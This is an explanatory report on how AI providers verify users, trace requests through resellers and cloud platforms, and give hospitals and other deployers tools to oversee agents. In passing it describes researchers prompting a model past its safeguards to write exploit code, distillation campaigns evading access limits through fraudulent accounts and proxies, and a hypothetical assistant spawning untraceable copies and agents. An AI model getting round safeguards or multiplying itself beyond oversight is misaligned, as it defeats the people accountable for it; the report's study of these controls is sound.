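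The companies' defenders can point out that Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, keep any lower tier for which it qualified, and continue using the generally available models to review code and fix known flaws. Individuals can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. Anthropic also publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant.

Reapplication helps honest applicants a good deal, but it also helps malicious ones. In the example with 10,000 applicants, if every refused applicant reapplies once and the second review is independent of the first with the same error rates, the number of honest organisations still shut out falls from 495 to about 25, while malicious admissions rise from 10 to 19. A provider can do better by recording why it refused an applicant and asking for evidence on that point. Neither kind of retry helps a firm refused only because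 of its country.

Lower tiers suit most hospitals, which need to fix flaws but rarely to exploit them. They don't help a penetration-testing firm much, because they block its main work. Public criteria are useful only if they are complete. By December, Anthropic had removed the October list of reasons for refusal from its programme page, so a firm refused because of its legal environment might spend weeks collecting certificates that make no difference.

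Somebody has to be able to refuse access to a model that can attack a power grid, and for now only the provider can. Its decisions should still be open to review. A refused applicant should get a specific reason and be able to appeal to somebody who doesn't work for the provider. Providers could also publish their refusal rates by country and by size of applicant, which would show whether small and foreign firms are refused more often.

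Sharing the decision with independent accreditation bodies is more promising than having governments take it over by licensing users, because a government would probably be even less welcoming to foreigners. Anthropic already accepts a CREST accreditation as proof that a firm does genuine testing work, so an accredited firm depends less on the opinion of Anthropic's reviewers. Accreditation costs money, though, and the Leeds firm didn't have it.

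## Tracing users behind resellers, cloud platforms and other companies' products

All these checks cover the organisation that signs up, which in the claims case is the software company. The hospital group never applies to the model's provider, and its billing clerk probably doesn't know which model she uses. A provider can therefore check its direct customer thoroughly and still not know who is behind the requests.

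### What each company knows about the user

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to appeal 30 rejected claims. The companies in the chain know very different amounts about who asked:

| | What it knows about the user | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | The clerk's name, login and device, and the time | Nothing, if it keeps logs |
| Software company | The hospital group's contract, billing details and customer number | Which clerk it was, unless the agent passes on her login |
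| Cloud platform | The software company's account number and payment details; the network addresses that send the requests | Which hospital it was, or how many hospitals share the account |
| Provider of a model on Bedrock | Nothing about individual requests | All of the above |

If the software company bought directly from the provider, the provider would know what the cloud platform knows here. A network address might identify the hospital, but not if the software company routes every customer's requests through its own servers.

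The requests include the patient's record, so the company that runs the model learns more about the patient than about the person using the agent. It might guess the hospital from the letterhead on an appeal, but a fraudster can fake a letterhead.

When something looks wrong, the cloud company can act only against the software company's account, which may serve 50 hospitals. The software company could easily attach a code such as "customer 31" to each request and keep the list of names itself. The cloud company could then ask the software company to stop customer 31. This works only if the software company is honest, since a dishonest one could put all its traffic under one code or make up new codes every day.

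### Forbid, approve or delegate

OpenAI forbids indirect access to Daybreak, its programme for verified security work. An approved company may not resell its access, pass on other people's requests or build the access into a product. OpenAI tells approved companies that also serve customers through its models to turn Daybreak on only in separate, internal projects. Under this rule, there should be no users further down the chain for OpenAI to identify. But OpenAI still has to notice when a company breaks the rule, and a tester who passes on a stranger's requests looks much like one who has a lot of their own work.

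In its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic approves each service or product separately, once it has approved the company itself for internal use. It distinguishes three kinds:

- In a managed service, the company's own staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, customers use something the company has built, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work under its lowest tier, and only if the company lets it retain data.
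- An unconstrained product is anything else that customers use, such as one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

The penetration-testing firm in Leeds could therefore work for hospitals as a managed service if Anthropic approves. It would have to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its access.

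It makes sense to sort products by how much the customer can steer the model, because a criminal needs to steer it. A client who wanted to attack a competitor would have to persuade the Leeds testers that the competitor's network was his own. However, Anthropic's list of what to prepare doesn't include clients' names or proof that they own the systems, which leaves that check to the testers.

So even this approach partly relies on the third, making the intermediary check its own customers. The intermediary is usually in the best position to do this. The company that makes the claims agent has visited the hospitals, signed contracts with them and sent them invoices. But it loses a sale every time it turns a customer away, and it may not want to show its customer list to a provider that could start selling to those customers directly.

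An outside auditor could deal with both problems by examining a random sample of customer files without passing on the names. If the company had skipped the check for 10% of its customers, a sample of 30 files would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of theirs. The threat of losing the account would then give the company a reason to do the checks.

A provider can also verify the end customer directly and leave the sale to the intermediary. Anthropic does this on some third-party platforms that run on Claude. The customer asks the platform for an enrolment link, confirms the connection between the two accounts in Anthropic's Verification Portal, and applies to Anthropic directly. This suits a security team that wants special access enough to fill in a form, but it would not work for a billing product.

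Approving each product is the best of these options for models that can break into networks, because it lets small hospitals buy expert help that a ban would deny them. For ordinary products such as the claims agent, a check by the intermediary with occasional audits should be enough.

### Linking a cloud account to an organisation

A company may verify itself with Anthropic under one account and use Claude through a cloud platform under another. Anthropic then needs to know that both accounts belong to the same organisation.

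To verify a cloud account, one of the company's administrators signs in to the Verification Portal with a free Anthropic account and enters the cloud account's details. For AWS, she enters the 12-digit account number and then creates a "verification role", a limited set of permissions inside the AWS account. For Google Cloud, she enters a project ID and runs a command that the portal displays. For Microsoft Foundry, she has to deploy a Claude model before she runs the commands. These steps are meant to prove that she is an administrator of the cloud account, so that a stranger who knows only the account number can't claim it.

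She then applies to the programme and, after approval, turns on the new access for each linked account. The company can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add one later without applying again. On Google Cloud's own agent platform, she must also switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location, because linking identifies the customer to Anthropic but doesn't show what the customer does.

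On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is open only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, which the programme normally requires. AWS's own reviewers don't pass content on, so Bedrock presumably lacks a way for Anthropic to take part in the review.

Linking identifies only the account holder. If the software company that makes the claims agent linked its AWS account, Anthropic would learn that company's name but nothing about the 50 hospitals. The hospital group could instead rent the model through its own cloud account and buy only the agent program from the software company. It would then be a direct customer, and the cloud company would send it any questions about misuse. A large hospital group could manage this, but a clinic with a part-time IT contractor might struggle.

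### The copying campaigns of February 2026

Some customers try hard to hide their identity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic said that these three had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

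A competitor made these accusations, and TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly at the time. But OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account. If an exchange is roughly one request, the hospital group's claims agent sends that many in six hours. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but the average account wouldn't have stood out by volume, so Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of accounts belonged together.

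VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Proxy services, which pass on requests to hide the real sender, resold access to get round the restrictions on China. The accounts mixed requests meant to copy Claude with legitimate ones. Anthropic reportedly traced the accounts through shared network addresses, payment patterns and data that pointed to particular researchers.

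A Know Your Business check on every account would have made it far more expensive to open 24,000 of them. It would be less effective against a reseller, which needs only a few accounts and can be a registered company with many real customers. Stricter checks on direct customers may also send more business to resellers, because customers who can't pass will look for a company that has passed and will sell them access. That's a good reason to combine such checks with rules on resale, and to treat an account that seems to serve many unrelated people as a reseller even if its holder applied as something else.

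### The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to sort its users in a way it couldn't. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of security partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter didn't give details of the security concern.

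The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It tested eight models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and others from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but other researchers could check this result.

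Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the government that issued the order was willing to export advanced AI chips to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was.

Access came back in stages:

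- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were around 100 of them, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or for "deemed" exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.
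- On 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide. It promised to bring the model back on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards.

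More notice would have helped Anthropic only a little. An email address or payment card doesn't show a person's citizenship, and a network address shows at most where the person is. Even a photo ID may not show citizenship, because Anthropic's identity check accepts driving licences, which usually don't state nationality.

Other companies' products make the problem much worse. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients that a deemed export can happen when a foreign employee uses a controlled model indirectly, or when a company's systems automatically send that employee's requests to it. If the claims agent had run on Fable 5, a Canadian clerk in Ohio could have made the hospital group's use unlawful without knowing she was using Claude. Her employer's personnel office might know her nationality, but nobody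 else in the chain would.

If a government insists on such a rule, the hospital, as the employer, could confirm which users are eligible, and the agent could attach a yes or no to each request. The provider would then never need to see a passport. Hospitals would have to set this up beforehand, and the provider would still be relying on their word.

Approving organisations was much more practical. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government approved about 100 within two weeks, and that it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Organisations also seem a better target than nationalities, because the worry was about people who get round safeguards, and an American criminal can do that as easily as a foreign one.

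### Identifiers for agents

The methods discussed so far identify who sends requests to a model. People who deal with an agent can see what it does but may not know who is responsible for it. For example, an insurer that receives 4,000 false claims through its website wants to know who sent them, whichever model wrote them.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

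The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity the law might need here. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. Thin identity is enough for the claims agent because the hospital group can pay for its mistakes.

Even thin identity won't come about by itself. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an agent risks being sued over it, so even careful, honest people would rather their agents were hard to trace.

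One proposed solution is a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It would hold a digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. A managing agent could give other agents limited permissions, for example to submit claims but not to borrow money. Since the owners would have to be identifiable people, every certified action could be traced to them.

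The paper argues that thick identity would follow too. Agents need money and computing power, which the A-corp would hold, so the agents managing it would try to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it depends on agents being able to identify each other's goals, which researchers still find difficult.

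Certificates can help trace an AI agent to the organization using it without requiring a new kind of company. Suppose a registry issues a hospital group's AI agent a certificate stating that it may submit outpatient claims until 31 December. The agent signs each claim with a secret key, and the insurer's website checks the signature against the certificate. If the claims turn out to be false, the insurer immediately knows which hospital group to contact, even though the model's provider doesn't. But the signature doesn't show which clerk gave the order, and anyone who copies the key can sign as the hospital group.

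### Capital for agents that nobody answers for

Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, call an agent untethered if nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Its owner may have died or deliberately set it free, or may be a shell company with no money. As a thought experiment rather than a recommendation, they ask whether the law could make such agents hold capital, so that bad behaviour would cost them something.

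The idea is similar to capital rules for banks, which behave more cautiously when their own money is at risk. It would work only if an agent kept the same identity from the offence to the penalty and valued money, and if courts could seize that money. Cowen and Pearson expect most agents to value money because they need computing power to run.

The registration rule would apply to the companies an agent deals with, because nobody can order an untraceable agent to register. Firms that rent out computing power would refuse agents without credentials, and anyone who did business with an unregistered agent might be liable for what it did. Cowen and Pearson admit that private hardware, stolen credentials and careless providers would leave gaps, so the rule would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Broughel answers that financial regulation has similar gaps, since people still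 use fake identities and shell companies, and that this is no reason for banks to stop checking their customers.

Deciding how much capital to require is harder. Suppose an agent has to deposit $50,000 and sees a chance to make $80,000 from a fraud that costs its victims $2 million. Losing the whole deposit would still leave it $30,000 ahead. A much larger deposit would deter it but would also drive agents towards countries and companies that don't require deposits. Cowen and Pearson consider compulsory insurance, as for drivers, but insurers need an agent's record to set its premium, and an agent that can drop its identity after a claim can drop its record too.

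They also worry that whatever makes the decision may not be what pays the fine. An agent could use its registered identity for honest business and act without it to break the law. A deposit would at least give victims some compensation. That seems a better argument for deposits than deterrence, because compensation doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

For providers that host their own models, untraceable agents should be rare, because an agent that calls a hosted model uses somebody's account, even if it's a reseller's. Such agents are more likely to run on open weights and rented chips, so the company that rents out the chips would have to do the checking.

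### The privacy objection

Tracing every user would also put users' privacy at risk. If each company passed names up the chain, a few AI and cloud companies would hold a register of who asked what, which both thieves and governments would want. It could reveal more than bank records, which show that a customer paid a clinic but not what she asked about her pregnancy beforehand. An employee who wanted advice on reporting her hospital for fraud would have good reason not to ask an AI system.

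Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a less intrusive design, which came out of an August 2026 workshop on AI agents. A third-party registry checks who is responsible for an agent and issues it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. As with a number plate, the other party sees a number that only the registry can connect to a name. "Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different number, so two insurers couldn't combine their records to follow one hospital's agent.

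The registry can also hold a profile of the agent, listing the model it uses, the tests it has passed and what its owner allows it to do. Counterparties would ask for more of this when the risk is higher. A website that answers a question about opening hours might ask for nothing, while a bank might want proof of authorisation before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start on this with existing technical standards and no new law.

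The registry is the weak point, since someone who broke into it or bribed its staff could identify everyone at once. Splitting the records between two organisations would help, with one knowing which number belonged to which account and the other knowing whose account it was. Pseudonyms also do little good if the content identifies the sender. For example, a hospital's name appears on every insurance claim it sends, so using a number would not hide its identity from the insurer.

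A pseudonym is more useful between the software company and the cloud platform. If a fraud were traced to "customer 31", one of the software company's 50 hospitals, the cloud platform could block that customer's requests the same afternoon and leave the other 49 hospitals connected. It wouldn't have to wait for the hospital's name, which can take weeks to obtain through legal procedures while the fraud continues.

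## Supplying tools with which a deployer can oversee its system

Blocking "customer 31" limits a fraud that someone outside the hospital has already noticed. The hospital group would rather catch a bad claim before the insurer does, because it is responsible for the claim either way. It can't build most of the tools it needs by itself, because they have to connect to other companies' software.

Several ideas behind such tools go back to *Visibility into AI Agents*, in which Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that governing agents requires information about who uses them, where, why and how. They assessed three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They focused on agents already in use. Because they worried about privacy and about giving a few companies more power, they called for more study rather than immediate adoption.

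Agents are easier to oversee than human staff in one respect, because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, a developer can make them record their own activity in detail. But someone must still be able to find the one bad billing claim among thousands of good ones.

### Seven things the billing office must be able to do

| The hospital group must be able to... | Input | Output | What only its suppliers can provide | How to test it |
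|---|---|---|---|---|
| know which agents are running | Each agent's start, stop, version and owner | A live list, including helper agents that another agent started | A signal whenever the program starts an agent | Run a test agent that starts a helper, and look for both on the list |
| limit what they may do | Agent, tool, amount | A decision to allow, refuse or hold each request | A check outside the model that runs before the tool does | Tell a test agent to send a claim for $10,001 |
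| see what they did | Prompts, tool requests, results, approvals | A searchable record that the hospital can export | The exact model version; a copy of what the program sent to the model | Pick ten old claims and reconstruct each from the log alone |
| approve risky actions | The proposed action and the evidence for it | Yes, no or a correction, with a name and time | A pause that lasts until somebody answers | Put known errors in the queue and count how many the clerks catch |
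| receive alerts | Log entries, insurers' replies, thresholds | A message to a named person | Notice of model updates and of safety flags on the account | Trigger an alert on a Sunday and time the response |
| stop them | An order from an authorised person | No new actions, and a list of unfinished ones | A stop that reaches helper agents and queued requests | Stop 100 test claims halfway and count how many still go out |
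| undo what they did | A list of completed actions | Corrected or withdrawn claims, and a list of what nobody can reverse | A unique number for every action | Withdraw a test claim |

The tests require a copy of the agent connected to an insurer's test system. The software company should supply this copy so that the insurer can try the stop button before a real incident.

A permission limit has to be in ordinary software, because the model may ignore an instruction such as "never send a claim above $10,000 without approval." *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) mentions Anthropic's hooks, which can refuse a type of tool request before it runs, and a tool from AWS that can reject a forbidden value inside a request. It also points out that such checks sit inside the program that runs the agent, so a session that never loaded the rule still produces a result. The hospital group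 can add a limit outside the program by giving the agent a login to the insurer's website that can submit claims but can't change the bank account for payments.

Stopping an agent is hard, partly because it may have started other agents. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had done so. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic stop works only for events that somebody anticipated, so a clerk also needs a button to stop the agent when something looks odd. The software company must also decide what happens to the claim in progress. If the agent halts after sending a claim but before recording the insurer's receipt, it may send the same claim again when it restarts.

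Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. The hospital can correct a claim and return the money, but it can't make an insurer forget a diagnosis. It makes sense to require human approval before irreversible actions.

Somebody has to act on an alert. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

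### A log record, field by field

Each claim produces several events, and each event needs a record. This invented one covers the moment when the agent asks to submit a claim for a scan:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 90417, with a fingerprint of record 90416 | Exposes later changes to earlier records |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Puts events in order |
| Claim | C-48213 | Connects everything that happened to one claim |
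| Session | S-2209, started by S-2201 | Identifies helper agents |
| Task | Clerk's login; "submit Monday's scans" | Shows who asked for what |
| Program | Agent 4.3, instruction file 31 | Allows comparison with the certificate |
| Model | Requested and received: version of 14 August 2026 | Reveals a reported substitution or update |
| Source data | Copy of the patient's record; authorisation field blank | Shows what the hospital knew |
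| Data sent to the model | Copy; no authorisation field | Shows what the model had to work with |
| Tool request | Submit claim: scan, $4,800, authorisation PA-77310 | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Permission checks | Authorisation field not empty: passed. Below $10,000: no approval needed | Shows which safeguards ran |
| Approval | None | Otherwise gives the clerk's name, decision and time taken |
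| Reported result | "Accepted" | Shows what the program told the model |
| Outside confirmation | Insurer's receipt 5582-A | Shows that the action really happened |
| Alerts | None | Shows whether anything flagged the claim |

A fingerprint here is a short code that software calculates from the data, and it changes if anyone edits the data. Because each record contains the fingerprint of the one before, nobody can alter or remove a record in the middle without leaving a trace. Somebody could still delete the most recent records, or rebuild the whole chain if they controlled it, so the hospital should store a copy where neither the agent nor the software company can change it.

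Published formats contain many of these fields, but they differ on which are compulsory. Kainan and Hershman's format for agent sessions requires a session number, the program's name and version, and a timed list of events. The model and the parent session are optional, but the hospital group should insist on both, because its certificate lapses when the model changes. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats system, time, input, output, operator and risk flags as mandatory. The tool also flags logs that staff keep by hand, that cover only a sample of events, or that don't identify the system's version precisely enough to reproduce what happened.

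*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds information about people, such as when authority passed between parties, whether anyone exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. This information is useful because "approved" can mean that a clerk studied the claim or that she clicked through a list of 50 claims.

The log contains copies of patient data, which make it as sensitive as the medical records, so few people should have access to it. Storage is cheap, though. If each of the agent's 20,000 weekly requests takes up 20 kilobytes, a year's log is about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

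### One wrong payment

On 1 December the hospital's finance software compares recent payments with its list of authorisations from insurers. It alerts the billing manager to claim C-48213. The insurer has paid $4,800 for the scan, but authorisation PA-77310 isn't on the list.

1. She searches the log for the claim number and finds the record above. The number was in the agent's tool request, so no clerk typed it in.
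2. She looks for its origin. It doesn't appear in the patient's record, in the data sent to the model or in the result of any earlier tool request. The model invented it.
3. She compares the two copies of the data. The hospital's record had a blank authorisation field, but the version that reached the model had no such field at all. The program had removed it.
4. She checks the safeguard that should have blocked the claim. It looks for an empty field, and by then the field contained an invented number. The claim was below $10,000, so no clerk saw it.
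5. She compares the program's version with the certificate. The certificate covers agent 4.2. The software company installed 4.3 on 9 November, and under 4.2 the program still passed blank fields to the model.

The certificate therefore lapsed three weeks earlier, unnoticed. She suspends the agent for every claim that needs an authorisation. She then searches for other claims since 9 November with a number that wasn't in the data sent to the model, and finds 23.

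If the log had contained only the model's output, she would have stopped at the second step and blamed the model. The model's provider could have correctly replied that its model does well when it receives the blank field, and the software company could have replied, also correctly, that its program never adds numbers of its own. The two copies of the data show how the faults combined and what the software company needs to fix.

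The search would have been harder if several companies' agents had worked on the claim. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that in such systems no single log captures the complete decision. If another company's agent had fetched the patient's record, the billing manager would have needed that company's log for the third step. The contract should give the hospital a right to that log, because the hospital's existing audit software probably won't help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a paper from a US government cybersecurity centre, which observes that companies' audit systems weren't designed for agents that delegate work to each other.

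### How much a clerk can approve

The hospital group might respond by sending more of the agent's work to a clerk. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a proper check takes 4 minutes. Sending 3% of the actions to a clerk means 60 checks, or 4 hours of work. Sending 20% means 400 checks and almost 27 hours, more than three clerks can do in a working day. If the hospital group doesn't hire anyone and one clerk still has 4 hours, she can spend only 36 seconds on each check.

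More checks can then catch fewer errors. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 actions are wrong, and that the riskiest 3% contain 12 of those errors and the riskiest 20% contain 24. A clerk who takes 4 minutes catches 80% of the errors in front of her, and one who takes 36 seconds catches 25%. (These rates are invented.)

| | Checks | Clerk hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 3%, properly | 60 | 4 | About 10 |
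| Riskiest 20%, in a hurry | 400 | 4 | 6 |
| Riskiest 20%, properly | 400 | Almost 27 | About 19 |

The last option takes nearly 23 more hours than the first and catches about ten more errors. At $30 an hour, each extra error caught costs about $70. That is worth paying for a $4,800 scan but not for a $40 blood test, so it would be better to choose which claims to check by the money at stake as well as the risk of error.

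There is good evidence that people approve things without checking them properly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. In hospitals, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

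People also defer to AI when they have time to think. Reed and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck in which participants followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted their own assessment and the other information they had. Reed and colleagues think the organisation that uses the AI is responsible for preventing such rubber-stamping through training and procedures.

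The supplier can also make errors easier to catch. An approval screen that shows only "scan, $4,800, PA-77310" makes it easy to approve the claim without checking it. If it also showed "this number does not appear in the patient's record", a clerk could spot the problem in ten seconds. Software that can make this comparison can also block the claim automatically, which would have stopped all 24 claims without a clerk. Human approval should be for questions that a rule can't settle, such as whether an appeal letter describes the patient's condition fairly.

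The hospital group can measure how reliably its clerks catch errors before approving by adding 20 known errors to the queue each month, with a technical block so that none reaches an insurer. If the clerks catch 12, their true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. A few months of results would narrow this wide range.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on logs and oversight apply only to high-risk systems, so they will cover the Lyon hospital group's triage tool but not an ordinary billing agent.

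The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a triage tool has to work out which events are relevant. A European standard on logging may help. Its draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

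The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider that supplies logs the deployer can't interpret therefore hasn't met this requirement.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state. *ComplianceAtlas* turns this into a practical test of whether overseers can disregard, override and reverse an output in the time available. In Lyon, a nurse would have to be able to ignore the tool's ranking, replace it, and, if it had sent a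 patient to the waiting room, call him back before he got worse.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Six months is short for a hospital, which in the United States can be sued under the False Claims Act six years after a false claim, and sometimes later. IAPP adds that most mid-sized companies have rules on keeping records but often can't show that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

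The wording about control fits agents poorly because their logs are scattered. The hospital may have the program's log while the cloud company has the prompts, or has stored nothing, and these articles don't require anybody to combine the records. Authorities can demand logs from a provider under Article 21(2), but again only those it controls. *Right to History* (2026) raises the opposite case, an agent running on somebody's own hardware. Article 12 assumes a central provider, but in this case one person is provider, deployer and overseer at once. A hospital that builds an agent on an open model would be in much the same position.

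*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* finds that the Act's rules on documentation and records for high-risk systems do not contain the words "agent", "orchestration" or "reasoning". The Act defines an AI system in the singular, so a model and several connected services count as one system with one provider and one deployer. This is simple to administer but doesn't help anyone find out which component failed.

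Legal researchers disagree about how much a plain event log achieves. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that it is insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a plain log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support the oversight Article 14 requires. The second view fits the text better because Article 12 doesn't specify what the logs of most systems must contain. But a provider that does only what Article 12 explicitly requires may leave its customer unable to explain a decision.

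Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act makes providers design oversight measures but doesn't clearly make deployers put them into practice. This reading is open to challenge. Deployers have to follow the instructions for use, which must include the oversight measures. The European Commission's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which suggests that implementation isn't optional. Until a court decides, the provider can reduce the doubt by writing the instructions as specific steps, such as "A nurse confirms every ranking below urgent", which are easier to enforce than "ensure appropriate supervision".

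China's AI safety framework calls for operators of large-model services to keep logs of both system and user activity, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). International rules for vehicle software already require records that people can trace from end to end. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says that agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent requirement, and predicts that the first one will follow an accident.

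### What Anthropic and OpenAI supply

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell oversight tools to large customers. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* describes a version of Claude for a whole workforce, with central sign-in, configurable data retention and audit tools. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*, each agent gets its own identity and permissions, much as a new employee would.

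| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Audit tools in Claude Enterprise; a full event history for agents that Anthropic runs | Full audit logs of agents' actions in Frontier |
| Exports | A Compliance API for Enterprise customers, since August 2025 | A Compliance API for ChatGPT Enterprise, since 2024 |
| Agent permissions | Hooks that can refuse a tool request; special access for chosen workspaces | An identity and specific permissions for each agent in Frontier |
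| Stop controls | The customer can interrupt an agent that Anthropic runs | The Decoder's report on Frontier's launch mentions none |
| Availability | Audit tools not included in individual and team plans | Frontier launched with selected companies and no public price |

(A Compliance API lets the customer's own software collect records of how its staff use the service.)

The permissions in the table control different things. With Frontier, a company could let one agent read patients' records and restrict another to submitting claims. The workspace setting described in Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* controls which people get special access. It doesn't limit what an agent may do with an insurer's website, so the customer needs hooks or its own software for that.

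Hardly any of this helps the hospital group, because its claims agent doesn't run on either company's platform. Claude Enterprise would record what employees do in Claude, and Frontier's logs would cover agents on Frontier. The billing office gets a log only if the software company builds one. Providers could make that easier by publishing a ready-made logging component for companies that build on their models.

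*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best available measurement of adoption and covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It recorded, among other things, whether each had approval requirements, monitoring and an emergency stop. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, or 56%. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The index relied on public information and correspondence and didn't test the agents, so some may have controls that it missed. But a hospital choosing between products reads the same documents, so it may miss those controls too. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

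### The reasoning text that deployers don't get

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Kainan and Hershman include this text in their log format, but a program can record only what the provider returns. OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning and shown a summary instead since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic moved to summaries for most customers with its Claude 4 models in 2025.

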